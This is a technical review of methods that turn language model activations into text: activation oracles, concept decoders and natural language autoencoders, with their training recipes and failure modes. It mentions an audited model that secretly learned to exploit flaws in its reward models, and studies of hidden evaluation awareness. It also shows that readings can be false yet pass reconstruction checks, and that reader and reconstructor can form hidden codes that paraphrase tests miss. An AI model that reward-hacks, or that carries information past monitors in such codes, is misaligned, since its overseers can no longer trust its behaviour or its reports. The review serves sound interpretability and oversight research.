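The narrow oracles were also less stable. On one test with Gemma-2-9B, the system-prompt oracle scored 91% at its best learning rate and 65% at its second best. The oracle trained on the full mixture was far less sensitive to the learning rate.

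### Faults in the recipe and attempts to repair them

Users of these oracles found that they often invented details or gave answers too generic to be wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced part of this to the LatentQA questions. Many are about details of a complicated instruction that a given activation may not contain. An oracle trained to answer them anyway learns to guess or give vague answers. The questions are also about what a user wrote rather than what the inspected model is computing.

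The replacement starts from reasoning written by Qwen3-8B, the inspected model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits one of these chains of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the activations there should plausibly contain the answer. For instance, they may indicate which approach the model is likely to take before it has written anything about it. Sonnet has to judge whether the activations contain the answer from the text alone.

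Bauer and colleagues made three more changes. For context prediction, they used Qwen's own chains of thought in place of outside text. They supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25, out of the model's 36. And they doubled the injection strength. To measure the effects they built AObench, a set of 11 tests with scores adjusted for chance:

| Training recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
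| Original | 0.244 |
| Original, with context prediction on the model's own text | 0.274 |
| Original, with the new question set | 0.310 |
| All four changes | 0.435 |

Using five layers added about 0.05, roughly half of which came from moving from the middle layer to layer 22. The stronger injection added only a little overall. The researchers call the improvements marginal in capability and substantial in everyday use, though the results in the table look stronger than that. They designed the benchmark around the same faults that their new questions were meant to fix, so some of the gain was to be expected. Language models graded the open-ended answers, and the researchers found these grades noisy.

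The number of positions matters too, even for the original oracle. When asked why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20, it did as well as Qwen did answering the same question from the full text. Anything that depends on a stretch of reasoning is probably spread over many tokens, so a poor answer from a single activation is weak evidence about the oracle's ability.

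*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) extends this approach. It feeds the activations from every layer of the inspected model into the corresponding layers of the oracle. For Qwen3.6-27B, the training mixture is 37.5% questions about the user and 37.5% context prediction on web text. Most of the rest trains the oracle to predict the model's reply, and 5% trains it to predict the next step of the model's reasoning.

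The original recipe does not always work unchanged on new models. Qwen3.6-27B is unusual in that only a quarter of the layers that move information between tokens use ordinary attention. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) reports that the original code attached the adapter only to that quarter, and training stalled at a higher error than usual. The code also took activations from positions shifted by one token. With both problems fixed, the new oracle's error on unfamiliar data was comparable to the Qwen3-8B oracle's.

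### Learning to read activations before learning to answer

Context prediction can also serve as a separate first stage, which trains a reader to interpret activations before it trains on questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared this with a first stage that takes much more compute, in which the reader is one half of a natural language autoencoder. In that stage, the reader first learns to summarise the text leading up to an activation, and then the autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations.

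Claude Opus 4.6 readers from four points in this process were each fine-tuned on the LatentQA questions. In the lower-compute alternative, readers were first trained to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation, using between 16,000 and 3 million sequences, and then fine-tuned on the same questions.

All the readers that started from the autoencoder beat one trained on the questions alone. But longer training on rebuilding didn't reliably help, and the version that had only learned to summarise sometimes beat the later ones. Readers that started from context prediction were often about as good. So most of the benefit may come from practice at turning activations into text of any kind, and the rebuilding stage may add little to question answering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder isn't currently the most practical way to get a strong oracle.

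On one test, the readers first trained on 2 and 3 million sequences of context prediction ignored the question and tried to write out the preceding tokens. The later fine-tuning had evidently not overridden this earlier training.

When Bauer and colleagues trained their oracle on tasks one after another, it forgot the tasks that were no longer in the mixture. They recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from other tasks. They still expect autoencoders to eventually become the better first stage. The comparison can't rule this out, because every reader in it finished training on the LatentQA questions that they consider poor, which may have limited them all.

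### Passing the answer through a list of concepts

An oracle gives an answer without any indication of what in the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, restrict what the reader receives so that a person can check this. An encoder first reduces each activation $a$ to a few active concepts:

$$a' = W_{emb}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

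The matrix $W_{enc}$ scores the activation against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{emb}$ turns the result back into a vector, which the reader receives in place of the original activation. The encoder selects concepts without access to the question, so it has to pass on information that is generally useful rather than tailored to one answer.

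The researchers first train the encoder and the reader together on web text. The inspected model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations of the last 16, and the reader predicts the next 16 tokens. The researchers then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the reader on questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

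The reader was trained on 78 such attributes and tested on two others, age and gender. After 36 million tokens of first-stage training, it was about as accurate as a LatentQA reader with access to the full activation. It did poorly when the encoder was an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so training the two parts together seems to matter. Restricting it to 16 concepts reduced accuracy on some more complex tasks.

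How much a person can learn from the list varies. In one test case, the system message indicated a male user and the question was about gender. The relevant concepts were automatically described as "the name 'Luis'" and "the token 'Jeff'". The reader may have relied on both names being masculine, but this is a guess. A person can use the list to narrow down what an answer could be based on, but not to see how the reader got from those concepts to the answer.

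### Labels exist only where the answer is already known

All of this training depends on examples for which researchers can obtain the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as the core limitation of supervised readers, because it keeps the training data narrow and leaves the rest to generalisation. No such examples exist for the questions of most interest. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, asks an oracle trained with the original recipe, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" None of the three kinds of training data shows what such a belief looks like in an activation, so the oracle's answer is informative only if its skill at describing pirates, sentiment and neighbouring words carries over to beliefs of this kind.

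Some evidence suggests that a reader's training carries over to fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from ordinary models, yet the oracles recovered some information that fine-tuning had added to copies of those models. But recovering one hidden fact doesn't establish that an oracle will reliably recover another, and someone who doesn't already know the answers can't measure how often the oracle is wrong.

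Even the existing labels are indirect. A LatentQA label records what the model was instructed to do, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the activations themselves. The labels for Huang and colleagues' questions about users are less indirect. Their dataset keeps a conversation only if the inspected model's answers to several questions all fit the same assumption about the user, so the label at least reflects how the model behaves. However, they had to choose the user attributes in advance.

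Bauer and colleagues trained the reader without labels, using reinforcement learning to reward answers that a language model judged to be specific, informative and not plainly wrong. Some test scores rose and others fell. They think the main obstacle was that the judging model couldn't reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

They also trained oracles on a set of hard, labelled tasks about chains of thought, published by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues in 2026. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. If that holds generally, oracles have little to offer where labels exist, since a probe is simpler and its accuracy is easy to check. Oracles would have an advantage on open-ended questions and properties nobody has labelled, but those are also the cases where wrong answers are hardest to notice.

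A negative answer is especially hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes two possible reasons for one. The activation may lack the concept, or the oracle may never have learned to put the concept into words, which the paper calls a blind spot. To rule out a blind spot, a researcher needs to test whether the oracle reports the concept in other activations known to contain it.

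## Can a reading be checked by rebuilding the activation from it?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains a reader without labelled answers, which researchers can't provide for activations whose content they don't know. The reader turns an activation into text, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Researchers can then measure how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the method for general readers, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. In later experiments, however, texts that were almost entirely false also produced accurate reconstructions.

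Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. They credit Chalnev with independently developing a very similar method, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with proposing a similar design in 2023.

### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of the same model:

1. The inspected model, which stays frozen, processes a text. The researchers save the activation $h$ at one token from a middle-to-late layer $\ell$ and scale it to length 1.
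2. The reader receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one token's embedding, the vector that normally enters the first layer. The reader then writes a reading $z$ of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor has only the first $\ell$ layers of the model. It processes the reading inside a second fixed prompt, and a learned affine map, of the same kind as in the tuned lens, turns its activation at the last token into the rebuilt activation $R(z)$.

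Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* why the reconstructor needs this map. The reconstructor produces its activation after processing a description inside a fixed prompt, while $h$ comes from the middle of an ordinary text. The two activations therefore lie in different regions of the same space, and the map moves the reconstructor's activation into the region of $h$.

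Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

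Suppose there are only two activations, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.8, 0), and the squared distance from each to the average is 0.36. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.96, −0.28) for the second, the squared error is $0.16^2 + 0.32^2 = 0.128$ in both cases, and the FVE is $1 - 0.128/0.36 \approx 0.64$.

The comparison with the average matters when activations have a lot in common. In this example, the cosine similarity between each activation and its reconstruction is 0.94, but a reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned (1, 0) would still reach 0.8.

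### Why the two models learn differently

The reconstructor's task is ordinary regression. It receives a text, and the training algorithm can calculate how to change each weight to bring its output closer to the known vector $h$.

For the reader, this calculation isn't possible. Its output is a sequence of separate tokens, and its weights affect the error only by making some texts more probable than others. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning. For the open models, they sample a group of readings of the same activation and give each one the reward

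$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

Training then raises the probability of the readings that did better than the rest of the group. If one reading leaves an error of 0.1 and another an error of 0.3, the reader becomes more likely to write texts like the first. Both models learn from every batch, so over time they adapt to each other.

This reward doesn't require the text to be in English or even to mean anything. The researchers therefore add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which Šekrst and Geld describe as comparing the reader's next-token probabilities with those it had before reinforcement learning began. The penalty grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge, so the reader can still change what it writes but is discouraged from drifting far from its original way of writing. This helps keep the text fluent but doesn't ensure that it is true, because a fluent false claim may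 be penalized no more than a fluent true one.

Small changes to the reward can also affect the text considerably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a logarithm to the reward, originally to deal with unusually large errors. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but at the same FVE the readings were much better written and more coherent.

### The warm start

Training is unstable if both models start as plain copies of the inspected model, because the untrained reader writes nonsense. In some early runs, the text got even worse while the FVE rose, so the reconstructor was learning to use text that people could not read.

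Fraser-Taliente and colleagues solved this by first showing both models examples of the desired text. They cut passages off at random points, saved the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They told Claude to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" at that point, and to make the final feature describe the very end of the text.

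One passage, about a political purge in sixteenth-century Korea, breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". In its description, Claude mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle, the cabinet meeting the narrative is about to cover, and the unfinished name "Joseon". The reader learns to produce this description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description.

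Claude never receives the activation, so its descriptions are guesses based on the text. The researchers admit that the prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, where Claude might guess at an assistant's thoughts, but they didn't study the effect carefully. The readings keep the style of Claude's descriptions, with short paragraphs and bold headings, throughout training, so some influence clearly remains.

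Chalnev's reader for Qwen3-8B is trained first on about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and prediction of neighbouring tokens, then on reconstruction. Not using Claude's guesses removes one source of bias, but the reader's initial writing style still comes from data that someone chose.

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount.

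High scores therefore take a lot of compute to reach. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. An activation oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B took 90 hours on newer processors. Using the reader also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens per activation. Reading every position in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens, and the researchers consider anything much longer impractical. Some of this length is probably unnecessary, since in one experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small length penalty made the readings about 40% shorter with little loss of FVE.

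### What an accurate reconstruction establishes

The reconstructor receives only the text. If the text carried no information about a particular activation, the reconstructor could do no better on average than guess $\bar{h}$, and the FVE would be zero. An FVE of 0.7 therefore shows that the readings carry a good deal of information about the activations they came from.

A true description could carry the information needed to rebuild an activation, but so could other kinds of text. Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and describing it. A library's shelf mark, for instance, lets a librarian find one book among thousands even if it contains nothing about the plot. Reconstruction tests whether a text can identify an activation in the same way.

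In Chalnev's results, the closest of 1,000 activations to the rebuilt vector was the right one 95.7% of the time. Yet when the source prompt was a word problem in which Alice gave apples to Bob, the reading at "She" got the general situation right but the person and the objects wrong, describing Sarah giving away marbles.

A reader could also get a good score by copying the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that readings sometimes quote the source prompt word for word. Full copying is impossible in their set-up, because readings have fewer than 500 tokens and the source texts are longer. But the reconstructor may not need the full text. In a quick follow-up experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor given only the last 64 tokens of the source prompt reached an FVE of 0.81.

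The reader in that experiment learned during its warm start to quote those 64 tokens instead of describing them. It quoted them badly, and the round trip began at an FVE of 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the usual start. After reinforcement learning, both versions reached about 0.67. By then the quoting reader wrote loose imitations of the source prompt, such as invented advice on hiring a web developer when the prompt was about a dispute over one. The experimenter had limited confidence in the result, but it suggests that very different kinds of text can get the same score.

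### Testing for a hidden code

Because the reader and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a code in which, for example, paragraph order or the choice between two synonyms carries information that a person wouldn't notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by changing the readings without changing their meaning. They paraphrased readings, shuffled their passages or translated them into French, then gave the results to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

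Rewriting the reading to remove contradictory claims also reduced the FVE a lot, as did summarizing it in two or three sentences. The researchers point out that both changes remove information, so the drop isn't clear evidence of a code. Still, the reconstructor apparently did better when the reading kept its contradictory claims, which can't all be true.

Other papers have also found that rewording a reading has little effect on the rebuilt activation. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had a model that wasn't involved in the training rewrite the readings of one released NLA. Rewriting a reading moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as replacing it with a reading of a different activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that reconstruction with Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B still works when the readings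 are paraphrased but fails badly when their content words are masked.

These tests are good evidence against a code in the wording, but they can't detect a code in the content. Suppose a reader always described texts about cats as being about greyhounds, and the reconstructor had learned to treat "greyhounds" as meaning cats. A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention greyhounds, so the reconstruction would still work.

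Dingeto found codes of this kind in small artificial experiments. The source texts were made by filling in the details of fixed story or marketplace templates, so the true details were always known. In all five runs of standard training, the reader filled some slots with false details that the reconstructor relied on. One of these slots was for a detail that the inspected model hadn't yet reached in the text, so the activation could not have contained it.

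To show that these were private conventions, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the reader's output. Changing a coded detail damaged the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with the independent one, while true details remained just as important. Dingeto reports no such code in the released Qwen reader, which seems to have a different problem, but the artificial runs show that standard training can produce codes that rewording would not reveal.

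### Do readings improve as the score rises?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they could tell in advance what an activation should encode, and checked whether that information could be recovered from the reading. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On a set of classification questions, the score of the reader for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. After the warm start, the readings evidently already contained most of the information these questions required.

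A model with access to the source prompt would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that the readings contain anything that isn't in the prompt. FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models, since the Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five tests.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and used a stricter test. They paired texts that share nearly all their words but give different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judging model had to answer the question for one text, first from that text's reading and then from the other text's. A reading that conveyed only that someone lent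 a book would help equally in both cases.

After the warm start, the right reading made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the wrong reading did. Within a few hundred training steps, this rose to three to eleven times. So reconstruction training adds specific information, and more than the small gain in classification suggests.

The same runs also produced more unsupported claims and worse writing as the FVE rose. Lek and colleagues combined the two problems into one index, which correlated with the FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes more false claims, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The researchers leave open whether better reconstruction must be accompanied by more false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that in the Claude models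 the writing got worse but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

### Planting a sentence about Carthage

If Claude's guesses shape the readings, a false idea in them might end up in the readings too. A separate group tested this in 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's published training code. They changed only the descriptions Claude wrote for the warm start. For comparison, they trained an NLA with the normal descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.70.

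In the first experiment, every description included the added sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Qwen is unlikely to hold this view, so if the sentence survived reinforcement learning, it would show that Claude could make Qwen appear to have opinions it doesn't have. After the warm start, the reader reliably ended its readings with this sentence. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the full run, the sentence had disappeared from all of them.

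The researchers attribute this to the length limit. A reading could have at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help tell activations apart, so the reader earns more reward by using the space for words that vary with the activation.

They then made the bias harder to separate from the useful content by asking Claude to work a love of Carthage into its descriptions. For example, one description compared the expected items of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 100 training steps, 9% of readings still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. When training ended after 780 steps, only two in 1,000 readings mentioned it, one of them referring to a Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection.

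This is encouraging only for biases that don't help reconstruction. A bias that varied with the source text could help the reconstructor, in which case training would not penalize it.

### Starting from false descriptions

In the most important experiment, the researchers told Claude to identify each text's relevant features and then, instead of describing them, write related statements that were entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. It didn't follow the instruction perfectly, since it almost always quoted the text's last words correctly.

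The researchers trained one NLA on these descriptions and compared it with the normal one on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each reading into claims and judged whether each was true of the input text, giving partial credit to claims that were partly right.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when rebuilding from Claude's descriptions | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
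| Claims true of the input text, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the input text, after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false start lowered the FVE a lot at first, but by the end of training it made almost no difference. Judged by FVE alone, the two NLAs would have seemed equally good, even though 99.3% of the claims in the readings from the NLA with the false start were untrue of the input text.

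Rewarding reconstruction made the false-start reader's claims slightly more accurate, but it made the normal reader's claims less accurate. After the normal reader had learned from Claude's guesses, which were based on the text alone, 21% of its claims were true. That share fell to 7.6% after it was rewarded for reconstruction.

One test passage was about strength training and broke off at "manual exer". The normal reader described marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people, while the false-start reader described a book on exercise programmes. Both quoted sentences that weren't in the passage but correctly gave its ending as "exer".

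### How can false readings work?

The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that a few true details, especially the last token of the source text, are enough to rebuild much of the activation. Claude had quoted that token correctly even when told to write falsehoods, so the false-start reader could learn to report it from the beginning.

Other evidence supports this. Readings for the open models usually have three paragraphs, and the last one describes the final token. In an analysis of Anthropic's NLA for Gemma-3-12B, deleting that paragraph greatly increased the reconstruction error, while deleting the other two had little effect. Another NLA from the project with the false start used only the last paragraph of each of Claude's descriptions in its warm start. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, nearly as high as the full version's.

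The second explanation is that the false claims are systematically related to the text, and the reconstructor learns the relationship. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on number sequences written by another model picks up that model's preference for some animal. Claude's falsehoods about a text on textiles may differ from its falsehoods about a text on cooking in ways that reveal the topic. This would be a code in the content, like those in Dingeto's artificial experiments. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, so there is currently much more evidence for the first, although both could be true.

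Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen reader also fits the first explanation. He changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected only 28% of topics that the activation was known to encode. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the general meaning of a reading and hardly at all on its specific facts, most of which the activation doesn't contain. A quoted final token could also account for some of the score, since masking the content words would often remove that token too.

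The false-start experiments used one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's training run. The smaller dataset is probably not the main reason for the low rate of true claims. Lek and colleagues had another model judge the claims made by Anthropic's released reader for Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge found no support in the source text for about 93% of them. The choice of model seems to matter more, because Claude Opus 4.6's readings contain far more true claims than Qwen's. Nobody has reported a false-start experiment with a model of that size, so it is unknown whether a stronger reader would recover from a false start.

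The judge also checked the claims against the text. A claim could be false of the text but true of the activation, for example if the model had misunderstood the text. But that could hardly account for 99.3% of claims, particularly when the two readers gave incompatible descriptions of the same activations.

### Comparing a reading with a close rival

A reward based on reconstruction never requires a reading to rule anything out. To measure the consequences, Denamganaï used the reconstructor to rebuild an activation from each of two candidate readings, then chose the reading whose rebuilt vector was closer to the original activation. This method chose the right reading in all 320 comparisons with readings of activations from other conversations. When the alternative was the same reading with one claim changed to something false, it chose the unaltered reading only 60.2% of the time. Guessing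 would give 50%, and the standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance.

The second figure needs some care because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's readings were true, and the other experiments show that they contain many false claims. If the original claim was already false, there is no reason to expect a better reconstruction from it than from another false claim. A fairer test would change only claims that someone had checked. Even so, the judge in this experiment had an advantage over any human reader because it could compare its results with the actual activation.

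Lek and colleagues identify a further weakness, which would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. Suppose a reading $z$ leaves several activations possible, with average $\mu$. For vectors of length 1, the expected error of a guess $u$ is $2 - 2\,\mu \cdot u$. The best guess points in the direction of $\mu$, which gives an error of

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert.$$

The reward therefore depends only on the average of the remaining possibilities. For example, if four equally likely activations point up, down, left and right, their average is zero, so the best possible error is 2. A reading that correctly rules out up and down halves the possibilities, but the average of left and right is also zero, so the reward does not increase.

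Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the reading and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", a reading that rules out "up" now improves the guess, so the reader gets credit for it. On the same three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with fewer writing defects and a smaller rise in unsupported claims. But it still rewards a reading for helping to predict the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may keep rewarding claims that the source text doesn't support.

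## How much does the reading depend on the prompt, the layer and the injection strength?

The same activation can give different readings if a researcher rewords the reading prompt, inserts the vector at another layer or scales it differently. Trained readers are less sensitive to some of these choices than untrained ones, but the choices affect every kind of reader. A success also means less if the researcher tries many settings and counts any correct answer, because some answers will be correct by luck.

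### The wording of the reading prompt

The activation is only one part of the prompt that the reader model continues. If the model gets little from the activation, the surrounding words largely determine what it writes.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues got stable results on LLaMA2 13B from five versions of the token identity prompt, each with different random tokens. This is reassuring, but it is an easy case, because random tokens suggest no topic and all five versions ask for the same thing in the same format. A prompt in ordinary language can vary in many more ways. Li and colleagues point out that, to find out which city an activation encodes, one could ask "What is the name of the city?" or have the reader complete the sentence "The name of the city is". They cite earlier research in which such choices strongly affected what language models wrote.

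Training a reader on questions doesn't remove this dependence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Opus 4.6 readers to answer questions, simple rewordings moved the scores up or down by about 10%, presumably percentage points. Their example compares "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question names a possible answer, so some of the variation may come from that hint. The researchers think their narrow training data made the problem worse.

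A 10-point swing is large compared with many of the differences between methods. On one test with models trained to keep a secret, Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracle was right 59% of the time, and the best competing method that reads a model's internals was right 52% of the time. A 10-point swing could reverse that order, although the swing was measured on other oracles and other tests.

For each of these tests, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand, used a separate validation set to choose the better one, and reported the results for that question. This is sound practice, and the competing methods also relied on manual tuning. But it requires examples with known answers. Someone who suspects that a model has an unknown secret has no such examples and may well pick the worse question.

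On yes/no questions, part of the problem is that the oracle tends to favor one answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether the inspected model was telling a user what the user wanted to hear, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing. But its logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No" was usually higher when the right answer was yes. Using this difference as a score gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, which means that a randomly chosen positive case had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

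This second measure also changed much less with the wording, probably because rewording a question makes the oracle more or less likely to answer "Yes" in every case. That changes many answers but leaves the ranking of the cases mostly intact. A single "No" from such an oracle therefore means very little. The logit gap behind that answer is more useful if the researcher can compare it with the gaps for other activations.

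### Questions that supply their own answer

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the NLA's readings suggested, well before the reply began, that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The NLA's prompt asks only for a description of the vector and doesn't mention users or languages, so the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker must have come from somewhere else, most plausibly the activation.

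If the researchers had instead asked an activation oracle, "Does the model think the user is Russian?", it could have answered yes without getting anything from the activation, because people rarely ask such a question without a reason. The difficult part is picking out one nationality from all the things the model might represent, and the question already names one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to an unprompted description than to an answer to a direct question. They also doubt that anyone would have thought of the right question beforehand.

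A question can mislead an oracle even if it doesn't suggest a particular answer. A "why" question assumes that there is a reason, and an oracle trained to answer will tend to give one. One oracle received activations from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks and responded with an unrelated explanation of why users choose memorable brand names.

A fixed, general prompt avoids these particular hints, though an NLA's warm start has already influenced what its descriptions contain.

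### The layer the activation comes from

Activations from early layers may lack context that attention has not yet brought in. Activations from late layers shift towards predicting the next token, which can make other facts harder to extract.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hernandez and colleagues as evidence for the shift in late layers. Hernandez and colleagues extracted attributes with a linear approximation, which kept working in late layers only when the attribute was the next token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that a more flexible mapping $f$ could recover the other attributes from late activations, but they did not test this.

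Trained readers also depend on the layer. Bauer and colleagues got their best average results at layer 22, but the best layer on average can be the wrong one for a particular concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed this in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had secretly learned to exploit known flaws in the models that score its answers. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced readings that mentioned these flaws. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often named particular habits that the flaws had caused, but never the flaws themselves.

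The researchers also used a layer two thirds of the way through the model for each of the three Claude NLAs in their main evaluations. In this case they knew to look earlier because previous work had found a matching feature just before the midpoint and none at later layers. Without that hint, a researcher could have read every token at the usual depth and concluded that the model had no such concept. Trying another layer also requires training a new NLA, because each one is trained to read a single layer.

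### The layer where the reader receives it

The injection layer also affects how much the original placeholder can influence the generated text. Suppose a researcher overwrites the activation at the placeholder "x" at layer 20. The reader has already processed "x" through 19 layers, so later tokens can still attend to the original "x" in those layers. The inserted vector replaces it only from layer 20 onwards.

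If the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, this problem doesn't affect the first generated token, because the reader computes that token directly from the overwritten position. So a test that needs only one token can work with late injection even though a longer description goes wrong.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. When Vicuna 13B described its own activations for "Paris Hilton", the readings from layers 1 to 6 moved from rigatoni to Hilton Hotels to Paris Hilton herself. From layer 7 on, the model wrote things like "x is a placeholder". The experiment always injected an activation at the same layer it came from, so reading a later activation also meant inserting it later. Either change could make the readings worse, and nothing suggests that the layer 7 activation had lost the information about Paris Hilton.

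Ghandeharioun and colleagues varied the source layer and the injection layer independently in their fact-extraction tests with GPT-J, which separates the effects of the two. Success was highest when both layers were early or in the middle, and it fell when either was late. They suggest trying other placeholders or patching several layers at once in future work.

Inserting the vector earlier leaves less trace of the placeholder. SelfIE inserts it at layer 3, and activation oracles insert it after layer 2. An NLA replaces the placeholder's embedding before the first layer, so no trace of the placeholder remains. The drawback for an untrained reader is that its early layers don't normally process such vectors.

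### How strongly to inject the vector

An activation has a direction and a length. Injection strength changes only the length, but this affects how much the reader's early layers change the direction. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives. Most models rescale the input to a standard length before computing the update, so a longer vector doesn't get a proportionally longer update, and its direction tends to change less.

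Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that NLAs need a strength well above the length of an ordinary token embedding because a long vector can pass through the early layers with little change until it reaches layers that can interpret it. For example, suppose that a layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to the inserted vector. If the inserted vector also has length 1, the sum points 45° away from the original direction. If the inserted vector has length 10, the sum points only about 6° away. They didn't study the mechanism closely.

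To choose the strength, the researchers trained readers at several scales, once with the correct descriptions and once with randomly assigned ones. They looked for the scale at which correct descriptions gave the largest advantage, since a reader that gets nothing from the vector should do about equally badly on both. Based on results across several open models, they settled on a strength of about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the source layer. The reader is sensitive to this number, and they didn't adjust it again during reinforcement learning. In informal experiments, replacing the fixed number with a learned affine map gave a small improvement.

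Activation oracles scale the inserted vector to the length of the placeholder's activation and add it to that activation instead of replacing it, so the original activation still contributes to the result. If the two vectors are at right angles, their sum points 45° away from the inserted vector. Doubling the injection strength reduces this angle to about 27°.

When Bauer and colleagues doubled the injection strength, the overall gain was small, but the score on their tests for invented or plainly wrong details rose from 79% to 85% (higher is better). Their explanation is that language models tend to give all tokens roughly similar weight, whereas here the entire answer depends on a single token.

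They also tried replacing the embedding, as NLAs do, and every such run on Qwen3-8B did significantly worse than adding after the second layer. They ran no formal comparison, and NLAs do work, which suggests that a reader can learn to use either method. They hypothesize that the first layer changes the direction of the vectors far more than later layers do, so a vector inserted after the first layer is more similar to the vectors around it.

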